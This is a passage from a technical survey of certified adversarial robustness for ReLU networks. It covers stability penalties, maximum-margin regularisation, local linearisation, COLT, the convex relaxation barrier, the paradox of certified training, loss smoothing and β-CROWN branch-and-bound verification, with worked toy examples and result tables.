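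The penalty on absolute weights, a standard technique, produced most of the improvement. The stability penalty then made solving 13 times faster at ε = 0.1, 8 times faster at ε = 0.2 and 4 times faster at ε = 0.3. These speedups exclude the time spent preparing each MILP, which was longer than the solving time for the stabilised networks. With preparation included, the average time per image at ε = 0.1 fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a factor of about three. A stability penalty roughly four times as heavy made solving 65 times faster than with no stability penalty, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

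Interval bounds misclassify some stable units as unstable, and the penalty then restricts these units for no benefit. Xiao and colleagues reduced this error by cancelling terms across layers. Suppose z lies between 0 and 1 and two units receive z + 2 and 2 − z. Both units are always on, so z cancels and their outputs sum to exactly 4, whereas plain intervals only place the sum between 3 and 5. In the third layer of the stabilised MNIST network, the exact solver found an average of 14.7 unstable units, compared with 33.5 for plain intervals and 19.0 for the improved version.

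Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10. In the next table, "error found" is the share of test images for which PGD or the solver found an adversarial example, whichever share is higher. The true error lies between this figure and the certified error. All four networks include the sparsity measures.

| ε | Stability penalty | Clean error | Error found | Certified error | Unstable units | Mean solving time |
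|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | No | 35.36% | 49.77% | 54.47% | 360 | 21.8 s |
| 2/255 | Yes | 38.88% | 52.21% | 54.07% | 234 | 13.5 s |
| 8/255 | No | 49.31% | 68.72% | 92.91% | 666 | 82.9 s |
| 8/255 | Yes | 59.55% | 77.26% | 79.73% | 54 | 22.3 s |

At 8/255, the stability penalty lowered the certified error by 13 points, mainly because the solver finished on more images. The network trained without the penalty has a true error between 68.72% and 92.91%, so it may well be the more robust of the two. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units. Interval training reached a certified error of 67.96% at this radius, also in 2018.

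Robust training can make units stable without any such penalty. Tjeng and colleagues found many provably stable units in all the robustly trained networks they examined, even though the training methods estimated the worst case in very different ways. In a network trained on the convex bound at ε = 0.1, the number of unstable units rose abruptly once the test radius exceeded the training radius.

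### Moving the region boundaries away from the data

Croce and colleagues worked on the regions directly. A linear function changes by at most ε times the sum of its absolute coefficients inside an ε-box. If a hidden unit j has the input tⱼ(x), the box can therefore grow to |tⱼ(x)| / ‖∇tⱼ(x)‖₁ before it touches the surface where that unit switches. The distance from x to the edge of its region is the smallest of these values:

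d_B(x) = min over hidden units j of |tⱼ(x)| / ‖∇tⱼ(x)‖₁.

The same calculation for the margins zₖ gives the distance to the decision boundary, assuming that the region's linear formula holds everywhere:

d_D(x) = min over rival classes k of zₖ(x) / ‖∇zₖ(x)‖₁.

For a correctly classified input, the network's prediction stays the same within a distance equal to the smaller of d_B and d_D. If d_D is smaller, the decision boundary lies inside the region, and d_D gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example without a solver.

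Both cases occur in the toy network. At the input (1, 0), each unit receives 1 and has weights whose absolute values sum to 2, so d_B is 0.5. The margin is 1.5 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so d_D is 0.75. The method guarantees a radius of 0.5, although the true radius is 0.75. At (1.5, 0), d_B is 0.75 and d_D is 0.25, so the guaranteed radius is 0.25, which is exact. At the original input (0, 0), d_B is zero, so the method guarantees nothing, although the network is robust there up to a radius of 1.75.

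Regions are tiny in an ordinarily trained network, which makes the guarantee useless there. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss, the maximum margin regulariser (MMR):

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D).

The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and each term is zero once its boundary is at least that far away. For a misclassified input, d_D is negative, so the penalty always applies. Moving only the nearest boundary at each step would make training slow, so Croce and colleagues average each term over several of the nearest boundaries and reduce that number as training proceeds.

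If d_B reaches ε, every unit is stable in the whole box, which is the extreme case of what Xiao and colleagues aimed for. The table compares convolutional networks trained with the methods. Croce and colleagues obtained the certified errors by combining Wong and Kolter's convex bound with the exact solver, which they limited to two minutes per image.

| Data | Training | Clean error | Error found | Certified error |
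|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | PGD | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| | Convex bound | 1.26% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 1.32% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| | MMR | 1.65% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| | MMR and PGD | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | PGD | 27.04% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| | Convex bound | 38.91% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 38.88% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| | MMR | 34.61% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
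| | MMR and PGD | 35.38% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

The figures for Xiao and colleagues' networks cover the full test sets, while the other robust errors cover the first 1,000 images, so small differences between them mean little. MMR alone does worse than the convex bound on both data sets. MMR combined with PGD gives the lowest certified error on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its certified error is six points higher than the convex bound's, though its clean error is lower. The combination's best result was on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, with a certified error of 30.7% and a clean error of 14.5%, against 32.4% and 21.7% for the convex bound.

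Croce and colleagues also removed the region term and penalised only the distance to the decision boundary. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, an attack needed perturbations with an average Euclidean length of 1.69 with or without the region term, but the length that a verifier could prove safe was 0.69 with the term and 0.35 without it. Moving the region boundaries thus nearly doubled the provable robustness, but it also raised the clean error from 0.93% to 1.51%.

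On a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, the regions became so large that d_D was exactly the length of the shortest harmful perturbation for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. Croce and colleagues compared these exact lengths with the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the shortest harmful perturbation. The attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than necessary on 2,330 images. For convolutional networks, however, d_D was exact on fewer than 0.1% of test images.

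### Penalising the curvature of the loss

Xiao, Croce and their colleagues wanted networks that a verifier could check. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, wanted cheaper adversarial training. They left the units alone and asked how far the loss itself departs from a linear function near each image. For a perturbation δ, they measure the gap between the real loss and the loss that the gradient at x predicts, and take the largest gap in the box:

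g(δ; x) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in the box of g(δ; x).

They first measured this gap during ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With one or two PGD steps per batch, γ was around 10, and the trained networks classified 0.0% of test images correctly under a strong attack. Apparently their gradients no longer led to the harmful inputs, as in the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under attack was about 46%.

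If a large gap goes with a failed attack, training can penalise the gap directly. For each batch, Qin and colleagues

1. choose a random δ in the box for every image;
2. take a few gradient steps on δ to increase g;
3. update the weights to reduce L(x) + λ · g(δ; x) + μ · |δ · ∇L(x)|, where λ and μ are fixed weights.

The last term keeps the linear part of the loss from rising too steeply. Both terms come from an inequality that holds for every δ in the box:

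L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x).

Training becomes faster because the search needs fewer steps. On a perfectly linear loss, a single step would find the worst corner of the box, and the penalty keeps the loss close to linear. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Qin and colleagues used two steps where their adversarial training baseline used 30. Training on 128 Google TPU cores took 7 hours, compared with 36 for the baseline.

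| Data and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| | Local linearity | 86.28% | 52.81% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| | Local linearity | 72.70% | 47.00% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | PGD | 64.10% | 6.30% |
| | Local linearity | 51.20% | 6.10% |

The ImageNet figures cover 1,000 test images. The gain is large at 4/255, but neither method works at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the newer method beats PGD training only under the strongest attack. Under a weaker attack, the PGD network scored 55.26% and the newer method's network scored 54.95%. An earlier network trained with TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, scored 52.58% under the strongest attack, almost as much as the newer method's network.

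With the exact value of γ, the inequality would give an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as a relaxation does. But finding γ, the largest gap, is another maximisation over a function with many peaks, and the gradient steps may return a value that is too low. The sum can then be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it does not certify robustness.

On the toy network at ε = 2, the penalty can be zero even though the network is not robust. At (0, 0) the loss is 0.03 and the software returns a gradient of zero, so the linear prediction is 0.03 everywhere in the box. The real loss on the right edge is 0.97, which makes γ about 0.94. But if the search for γ starts in the left-hand triangle, the gap is zero and there is no slope to follow, so the search gets stuck, as PGD did, and the penalty is zero.

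Qin and colleagues avoid completely flat regions by replacing the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), which is smooth and has a positive slope everywhere. They also need the smoothness because the inequality requires the loss to have a gradient at x. However, a softplus network has no linear regions, so a MILP cannot represent it exactly.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the same gap to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on an attack that needs little compute suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. This method, too, encourages robust behaviour at the points it examines but gives no guarantee for the rest of the box.

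### COLT: attacks inside a relaxation

Balunović and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, combined attacks with relaxations by running PGD inside the relaxation. Their method is called convex layerwise adversarial training, or COLT. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes it as a series of stages:

1. Train the whole network with PGD on the input box, with added regularisation terms.
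2. Freeze the first layer. For each image, compute a convex set that contains every value the frozen layer can produce from the box.
3. Run PGD inside this set, looking for hidden values that raise the loss, and train the remaining layers on the values it finds.
4. Freeze the next layer, compute the convex set for all the frozen layers, and repeat.

A weight κ rises steadily from 0 to 1 to make the transition between stages gradual. In the first stage, this increase shifts training from the ordinary loss to the regularised PGD loss.

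For the toy network, freezing the hidden layer leaves only the final sum to train. Real inputs produce pairs (r₁, r₂) with r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2ε, but a convex set built from the triangle relaxation allows sums up to 3ε. At ε = 1.5, the attack can reach r₁ = r₂ = 2.25, where the margin is −1, although no real input gives a margin below 0.5. The dead triangle is no longer a problem, because the margin is linear in r₁ and r₂ and the gradient leads to the worst point from any start. The attack at this stage therefore finds the triangle bound, 3.5 − 3ε.

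In earlier stages, the layers after the frozen ones still contain ReLUs, so the search can get stuck. COLT's training loss can therefore be above or below the true worst-case loss, and a verifier has to check the finished network separately.

Once training has frozen a layer, later stages cannot tighten its relaxation, so the earlier stages include regularisation terms to tighten it in advance. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) confirms that training against attacks on hidden layers is not enough to do this. In its experiments, strong hidden-layer attacks were easy to find when the relaxation was loose, but they lay far from its boundary, so training against them did not necessarily tighten it. The paper's method, AdvIBP, therefore also minimises the loss computed from the relaxation itself.

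On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, COLT reached a certified accuracy of 60.5% with a clean accuracy of 78.4%, according to the abstract of *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*. In terms of error, that is 39.5% certified and 21.6% clean. The best competing result in the abstract has the same figures as CROWN-IBP, with errors of 46.0% and 28.5%, so COLT improved both by about seven points. (The research group's own page lists slightly different accuracies, 58.1% certified and 78.8% clean, perhaps from an earlier version.)

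These proofs required a lot of computation. Balunović and Vechev warn users of their code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days. The training procedure is also awkward to tune, because each stage has its own perturbation radius and regularisation weight. COLT did best at small radii. IBP-R, SABR and TAPS, published from 2022 on, also combined attacks with relaxations but used simpler procedures.

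### Stability training for other uses of MILP

Verifiers have become much faster since 2018, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that they still cannot certify purely adversarially trained networks in reasonable time. Training therefore still has to make networks easier to verify.

Engineers who use MILP solvers for other purposes have now adopted the same idea. They train a network to approximate a slow simulation or an unknown function, insert this surrogate into a MILP, and use the solver to search for the best design or plan. The constraints are the ones Tjeng and colleagues used for verification, but the problem is harder for two reasons. The inputs range over the whole domain instead of a small box around one image, so fewer units are stable. The solver also has to find the optimum, whereas a verifier can stop once it has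 determined the sign of the margin.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) adds as many as three penalties to the ordinary training loss. The first is the width of the interval bounds, u − l, summed over all hidden units. The second discourages unstable units, as Xiao and colleagues did. The third, which is new, penalises the difference between the network's output at a training point and the value that the linear relaxation allows there.

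Suppose the toy network is a surrogate on the domain where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1.5 and 1.5. Each unit's input ranges from −3 to 3, so the two ranges have a total width of 12 and both units are unstable. At the training point (0, 0), the linear relaxation allows each unit to output 1.5 instead of zero. The network's output there is 3.5 and the relaxed minimum is 0.5, so the gap is 3. At (1.5, 0) the gap is 1.5.

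Changing a weight affects this gap directly through the linear constraints and indirectly through the bounds l and u. Tsay obtains the direct effect from the dual variables of the linear program, without differentiating through the solver. The penalty on the interval widths accounts for the indirect effect, so the two penalties together approximate the full gradient of the gap.

In tests on standard optimisation functions and a planning problem with uncertain outcomes, the penalties shortened solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy. The baseline networks were trained without any regularisation, which makes the gain look larger than it might against regularised networks. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary penalty on absolute weights had already made most of the MNIST images solvable. Tsay's networks predict a single number rather than a class,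 so the tests measured the solver's speed and did not measure robustness.

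## Why tighter bounds trained worse networks, 2019 to 2025

Linear bounds certify many more images than intervals do on a network that is already trained. Yet at most perturbation radii, training on intervals produced networks with higher certified accuracy than training on linear bounds. One possible explanation was that the linear bounds of 2018 were still too loose, in which case training on tighter ones would give better results than training on intervals.

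### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, worked out how tight such bounds can get when a method relaxes one nonlinear unit at a time, given bounds l and u on the unit's input. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable unit and computes l and u in the same way.

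Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to intervals, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's bound. It also applies to the Lagrangian bound of Dvijotham and colleagues, because even the best multipliers only reach the linear program's minimum. That is why the best multiplier for the toy network gave the triangle bound, 3.5 − 3ε.

Wong and Kolter's backward pass avoids solving linear programs, so on larger networks its bound can be looser than the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs to find out by how much. Each hidden unit requires programs for its lower and upper bounds, l and u, before the final programs for the margins can be solved. By their estimate, a network with 10,000 units requires about 100,000 programs for ten images, which would take 11 days at ten seconds each. They solved around 100 million programs on a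 cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

The table shows error rates for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The MILP solver ran for up to an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the table gives a range for the exact error.

| Training | ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Error bound at the barrier | Error bound, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
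| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Convex bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Convex bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's bound is at least 37 percentage points above the exact error. The best possible triangle bound reduces this gap by about ten points. For the network trained on the convex bound at ε = 0.3, the best possible triangle bound removes nearly the whole gap, but that network misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images.

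Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest distortion PGD found, using ten images per data set. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, PGD's distortion was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, even at the barrier. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the radius. Some of this gap may arise because PGD can miss closer adversarial examples.

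### Relaxing a unit together with its inputs

The triangle relaxation uses only the range of a unit's input t, from l to u, and leaves out how t depends on the previous layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) got past the barrier by including that dependence. Its method computes the smallest convex set that contains a unit's output together with each of the values that feed into it.

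In the toy network, the first unit outputs r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the upper side of its triangle is r₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2. The new relaxation has two upper sides:

r₁ ≤ x₁ + ε

r₁ ≤ x₂ + ε

Averaging them gives the triangle's upper side, so the two together are at least as tight everywhere. For the second unit, the corresponding constraints are r₂ ≤ x₁ + ε and r₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding r₁ ≤ x₂ + ε and r₂ ≤ ε − x₂ makes x₂ cancel:

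r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2ε.

The bound on the margin is then 3.5 − 2ε, which is exact.

The number of upper constraints on a unit can grow exponentially with its number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found an algorithm that takes a candidate solution and, in time proportional to the number of inputs, either confirms that it satisfies all of these constraints or returns one that it violates. A verifier can therefore add constraints as needed. Their faster verifier, which uses only backward and forward passes, still beat the best possible triangle bound in their experiments.

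This method still relaxes each unit separately. Multi-unit relaxations, such as kPoly, constrain several units jointly. For the toy network, a joint relaxation of the two hidden units can include r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2ε directly. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe kPoly as more computationally demanding than their own methods, but their methods certified more images in several of their tests.

The barrier thus limits one family of verifiers, and verifiers outside that family can give tighter bounds. Salman and colleagues expected tighter bounds to improve training too. They knew that interval training had done well, but wrote that "in all cases, tighter estimates should lead to better results".

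### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested that expectation with five bounds. They trained the same networks with each bound and certified each result with the bound used in training. Four of the bounds were intervals, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's bound, and CROWN-IBP with the linear bound kept throughout training (β = 1). The fifth, hBox, passes exact linear formulas through linear layers and stable units, but bounds the output of each unstable ReLU by the interval from 0 to u, the upper bound on its input.

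Tightness is the area under a curve showing the share of test images that each bound certified at each perturbation radius, for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. The other columns show certified accuracy after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, dense | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
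|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

Interval bounds are by far the loosest, but training with them gives the best result in five of the six columns and a close second in the other. Even the worst of these training objectives is much better than none. On an MNIST network with the same convolutional architecture but trained with PGD instead, the best of the five bounds, CROWN, certified only 11.9% of images at ε = 0.3.

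The comparison between intervals and hBox is the most informative because hBox is provably never looser than intervals, whereas for most pairs of bounds only experiments show which one is tighter. Any network and image that intervals can certify, hBox can certify too. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best network for the tighter bound therefore has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for the looser one. With a perfect optimiser, training on hBox could not do worse than training on intervals. It did worse on all six networks, so gradient descent must have failed to find better weights that existed.

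### Bounds that jump

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure partly to discontinuity. As training changes a weight slightly, some bounds change abruptly.

A network with a single unit shows this. It outputs max(0, x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and training can change only w. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is exactly 1, reached at x = −1. The interval bound is also 1, because the ReLU's interval starts at zero.

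CROWN's lower line for the ReLU has slope 1 if u is greater than |l| and slope 0 otherwise. Here l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, so the slope switches at w = 0. For w ≤ 0, the lower line is r ≥ 0 and the bound is 1. For w > 0, the line is r ≥ x + w and the bound is w. Wong and Kolter's slope is (w + 1)/2 here, which gives a bound of (w² + 1)/2.

| w | True minimum | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter |
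|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CROWN's bound falls from 1 to almost 0 as w increases past zero. At w = 0.1, its slope is +1, so a training step to raise the bound increases w. Lowering w by 0.1 would raise the bound much more, but the gradient does not reflect this.

One simple repair is to make CROWN always use r ≥ x + w for an unstable unit. This would remove the switch at w = 0, but as w fell towards −1, where the unit becomes permanently off, the bound would fall to −1 and then jump back to 1. Using the same line for units that are off removes that jump too, but leaves the bound at −1 when w = −1, two below the true value. Jovanović and colleagues tried both changes and many others. Removing one defect usually introduced another, and none of the modified bounds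 trained better networks than intervals did.

The full triangle gives the exact answer in this example because it keeps both lower lines, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x + w. The jump comes from the shortcut that makes CROWN fast enough for training. The five bounds in the experiment did not include the full triangle, so the paradox is about such shortcuts as well as tightness.

hBox jumps when a unit stops being unstable. Suppose we add the same constant c to the inputs of both hidden units in the toy network, with ε = 0.5. At c = 1, both units are always on, so hBox adds their formulas and gets r₁ + r₂ = 2x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The bound on the margin is 0.5. If a training step lowers c to 0.99, both units become unstable and hBox gives each of them a separate interval from 0 to 1.99. The bound drops to −0.48, although the true worst margin has risen from 0.5 to 0.52. The step improved the network,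 but the loss computed from hBox went up sharply.

### Bounds that bend

Wong and Kolter's bound never jumps, so jumps can't explain its poor results. In the one-unit example, the true minimum and the interval bound are flat, but Wong and Kolter's bound has a valley at w = 0. A larger network combines many such curves. The slope u/(u − l) has weights in both its numerator and its denominator, and each layer sums many of these fractions and uses the sums to compute the next layer's slopes.

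Jovanović and colleagues measure this complexity, which they call sensitivity, by shifting the first layer's weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient. They then ask what degree of polynomial in δ can appear in the formula for the final bound. For intervals and hBox the answer is 1, so the bound consists of straight pieces. For Wong and Kolter's bound and CROWN, the degree can reach

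2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the number of units per layer and B is the number of hidden layers minus one. With two hidden layers of 100 units, that is 60,000. This is only an upper limit, and a high degree does not have to mean many bumps. But when they adjusted the first-layer weights of a randomly initialised network to raise the lower bound on one output, gradient ascent on Wong and Kolter's bound did get stuck at a poor local maximum, while ascent on the looser interval bound reached a higher value.

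In 2021, Lee and colleagues also linked the paradox to the shape of the loss, by studying how smoothly the loss varies along the training path. Jovanović and colleagues object that this theory assumes a bound with no jumps, so it cannot cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened intervals. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount at both ends before each ReLU. Another varied the extra width between zero and that amount, changing it abruptly as the weights moved, so the bound was tighter but had jumps. With a fixed amount of 1, the continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0% on MNIST, and the version with few jumps reached 81.8%. With a thousand times as many jumps and about the same tightness, accuracy fell to an average of 57.0% across four runs, which differed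 widely.

Continuity and sensitivity do not predict the whole ranking. CROWN-IBP did better than Wong and Kolter's bound on all six networks, even though it has both defects and their bound has only one. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much each property contributes in a given setting. They also tested only large radii. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255, convex training had matched or beaten interval training, perhaps because a small box leaves fewer units unstable and stable units cause neither jumps nor bends.

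### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, then smoothing the loss should let tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried this. They replaced the loss L at the current weights θ with its average over random shifts of the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + σz) ],

where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the shifts. They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and has derivatives of every order, provided that L does not grow too fast, and that its local optima are less sharp.

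In the one-unit example with σ = 0.25, the smoothed CROWN bound at w = 0.1 is about 0.50 and its slope is −0.82, compared with +1 before smoothing. A training step now lowers w, towards the region where the bound is 1.

σ can be too small or too large. Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss of a small PGD-trained convolutional network along one direction. With σ = 10⁻⁶, a bad local minimum in the CROWN loss remained. It disappeared with σ = 5 · 10⁻⁵, but with σ = 5 · 10⁻⁴ the curve was almost flat, which would have left little gradient for training.

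Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient in two ways. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE) evaluates the loss at randomly shifted weights and estimates the gradient from those loss values alone. Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS) uses the gradients of the bound and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives the certified accuracy from their main illustration.

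| Bound used in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

Interval bounds trained the best networks with ordinary gradients, but under either kind of smoothing, tighter bounds trained better ones, as the optimisation account predicts. Smoothing also made interval training worse, so a generally better optimiser cannot explain the gains with the other two bounds.

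The practical advantage is much smaller than the theoretical one. The best smoothed result is 0.65 points above ordinary interval training and requires the full CROWN bound, which had exceeded the available memory on Jovanović and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Balauca and colleagues report that the advantage grows with network depth and that their methods beat the best existing ones on the same architecture in many settings.

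Why RGS works is also less clear than why PGPE does. An average of gradients misses a jump, because the gradient at each point describes only the slope there. In the one-unit example, the average of CROWN's slopes around w = 0.1 is about +0.66, which still points the wrong way. If RGS averages gradients this way, its success suggests that bends and local optima harm training more than jumps do.

By 2026, researchers had broadly accepted the optimisation account. De Palma, for example, attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity.

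### How interval training tightens its own bound

Training on interval bounds changes the network so that the bounds become tight enough for their smooth loss to be useful. Mao and colleagues studied this effect using propagation tightness, which compares the intervals that IBP computes layer by layer with the smallest intervals that would contain the real outputs. They showed that interval-based training increases propagation tightness and that other training methods do not, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) recount in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

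In the toy network, interval bounds are loose because they don't account for the way x₂'s effects on the two units cancel. Training on these bounds shrinks the weights on x₂. Multiplying both weights by a factor s between 0 and 1 leaves the true range of the rival's score at 0 to 2ε, while IBP computes a range of 0 to 2(1 + s)ε. The true width divided by the computed width is therefore 1/(1 + s), which rises from 1/2 to 1 as s falls from 1 to 0.

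This adaptation explains part of the loss in clean accuracy, because a network that avoids cancellation cannot freely subtract one feature from another, which image classifiers presumably need to do. Melis and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that too much of this regularisation worsens the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

### Functions that a bound can follow exactly

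How much a network loses depends on which functions it can still compute with exact bounds. For some functions, no arrangement of the network's units gives exact interval bounds.

The simplest case is |x|, which a network can compute with two units as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval bounds allow an output of up to 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation limits the first unit to at most (x + 1)/2 and the second to at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, so the triangle bound is exact.

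A deeper or wider network cannot make interval bounds exact here. Suppose some ReLU network computes |x| and intervals give its exact range for x between −δ and δ, however small δ is. The output reaches its maximum, δ, at both x = −δ and x = δ. For the interval upper bound to equal δ, each unit that feeds the output must be at its own upper bound at both points if its weight is positive, or at its own lower bound at both points if its weight is negative. At least one of these units must have a different value at x = 0, since the output does.

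The same reasoning then applies to the units that feed this one, and so on back to the first layer. There, each unit's input is a straight-line function of x. Such a function cannot have equal values at −δ and δ and a different value at 0, so no such network exists. (Switching units off does not help. A unit that is off at both ends for arbitrarily small δ is also at zero when x = 0.)

The triangle relaxation can also fail when there are two inputs. In the toy network, it overestimates the rival's score by ε. Removing this error requires a relaxation that treats the two units jointly, or each unit together with its inputs.

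However, if exactness is not required, networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, a result that Jovanović and colleagues attribute to Baader and colleagues, who proved it in 2020. Interval training reaches certified accuracy far below what this result would allow. The limits of representation also cannot explain the paradox, because hBox, the tighter bound, can certify everything that intervals can, yet training on it gave worse networks.

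## Branch and bound after training and inside it, 2020 to 2026

Jumps and bends in a bound cause trouble only when training follows the bound's gradient. After training, the weights are fixed, and a tighter bound lets a verifier prove more. From 2020 on, the leading verifiers therefore combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). Meanwhile, researchers who train small neural networks to control robots moved exact search into the training loop.

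### Keeping the constraints of a split

α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier built on the linear bounds of CROWN. A MILP solver solves a linear program for every case in its search tree. α,β-CROWN runs CROWN's backward pass for each case instead, which takes far less time but, in its plain form, loses part of what the split has established.

When a split fixes a unit as "off", the backward pass sets its output to zero, and when a split fixes it as "on", the pass sets r = t. The pass then minimises the margin over the whole box, however, including inputs at which the unit would be in the other state. This does no harm in the toy network, where the worst point of every case happens to satisfy the split. But suppose a skip connection adds 3x₁ to the rival's score, making the margin 3.5 − 3x₁ − r₁ − r₂. With both units off, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at most zero, so x₁ cannot be positive and the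 lowest margin is 3.5. The plain backward pass does not enforce these two constraints and returns 3.5 − 3ε, which is −1 at ε = 1.5. No units remain to split, so the search would end without an answer, and the verifier would not be complete.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues published a remedy, β-CROWN, which brings the constraints back through Lagrange multipliers. For each split, it adds to the margin a term that cannot be positive in that case. In the example, for any β₁ and β₂ that are zero or more,

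margin ≥ 3.5 − 3x₁ + β₁(x₁ + x₂) + β₂(x₁ − x₂).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is

3.5 − ε(|β₁ + β₂ − 3| + |β₁ − β₂|).

With both multipliers at zero, this is the old bound. With both at 1, it is 3.5 − ε, and with both at 1.5, it is 3.5, which is exact. The verifier raises the bound by gradient ascent on the multipliers and can stop at any point, since every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. In the backward pass, each multiplier is added to the coefficient of a split unit, which adds almost no computation.

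The α in α,β-CROWN is the slope of the lower line under an unstable ReLU. In the one-unit network max(0, x + w) + 1 at w = 0.5, changing CROWN's slope from 1 to 0 would raise the bound from 0.5 to the exact minimum of 1. α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes along with the multipliers, using the same gradient ascent. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers together give the same bound as the case's linear program.

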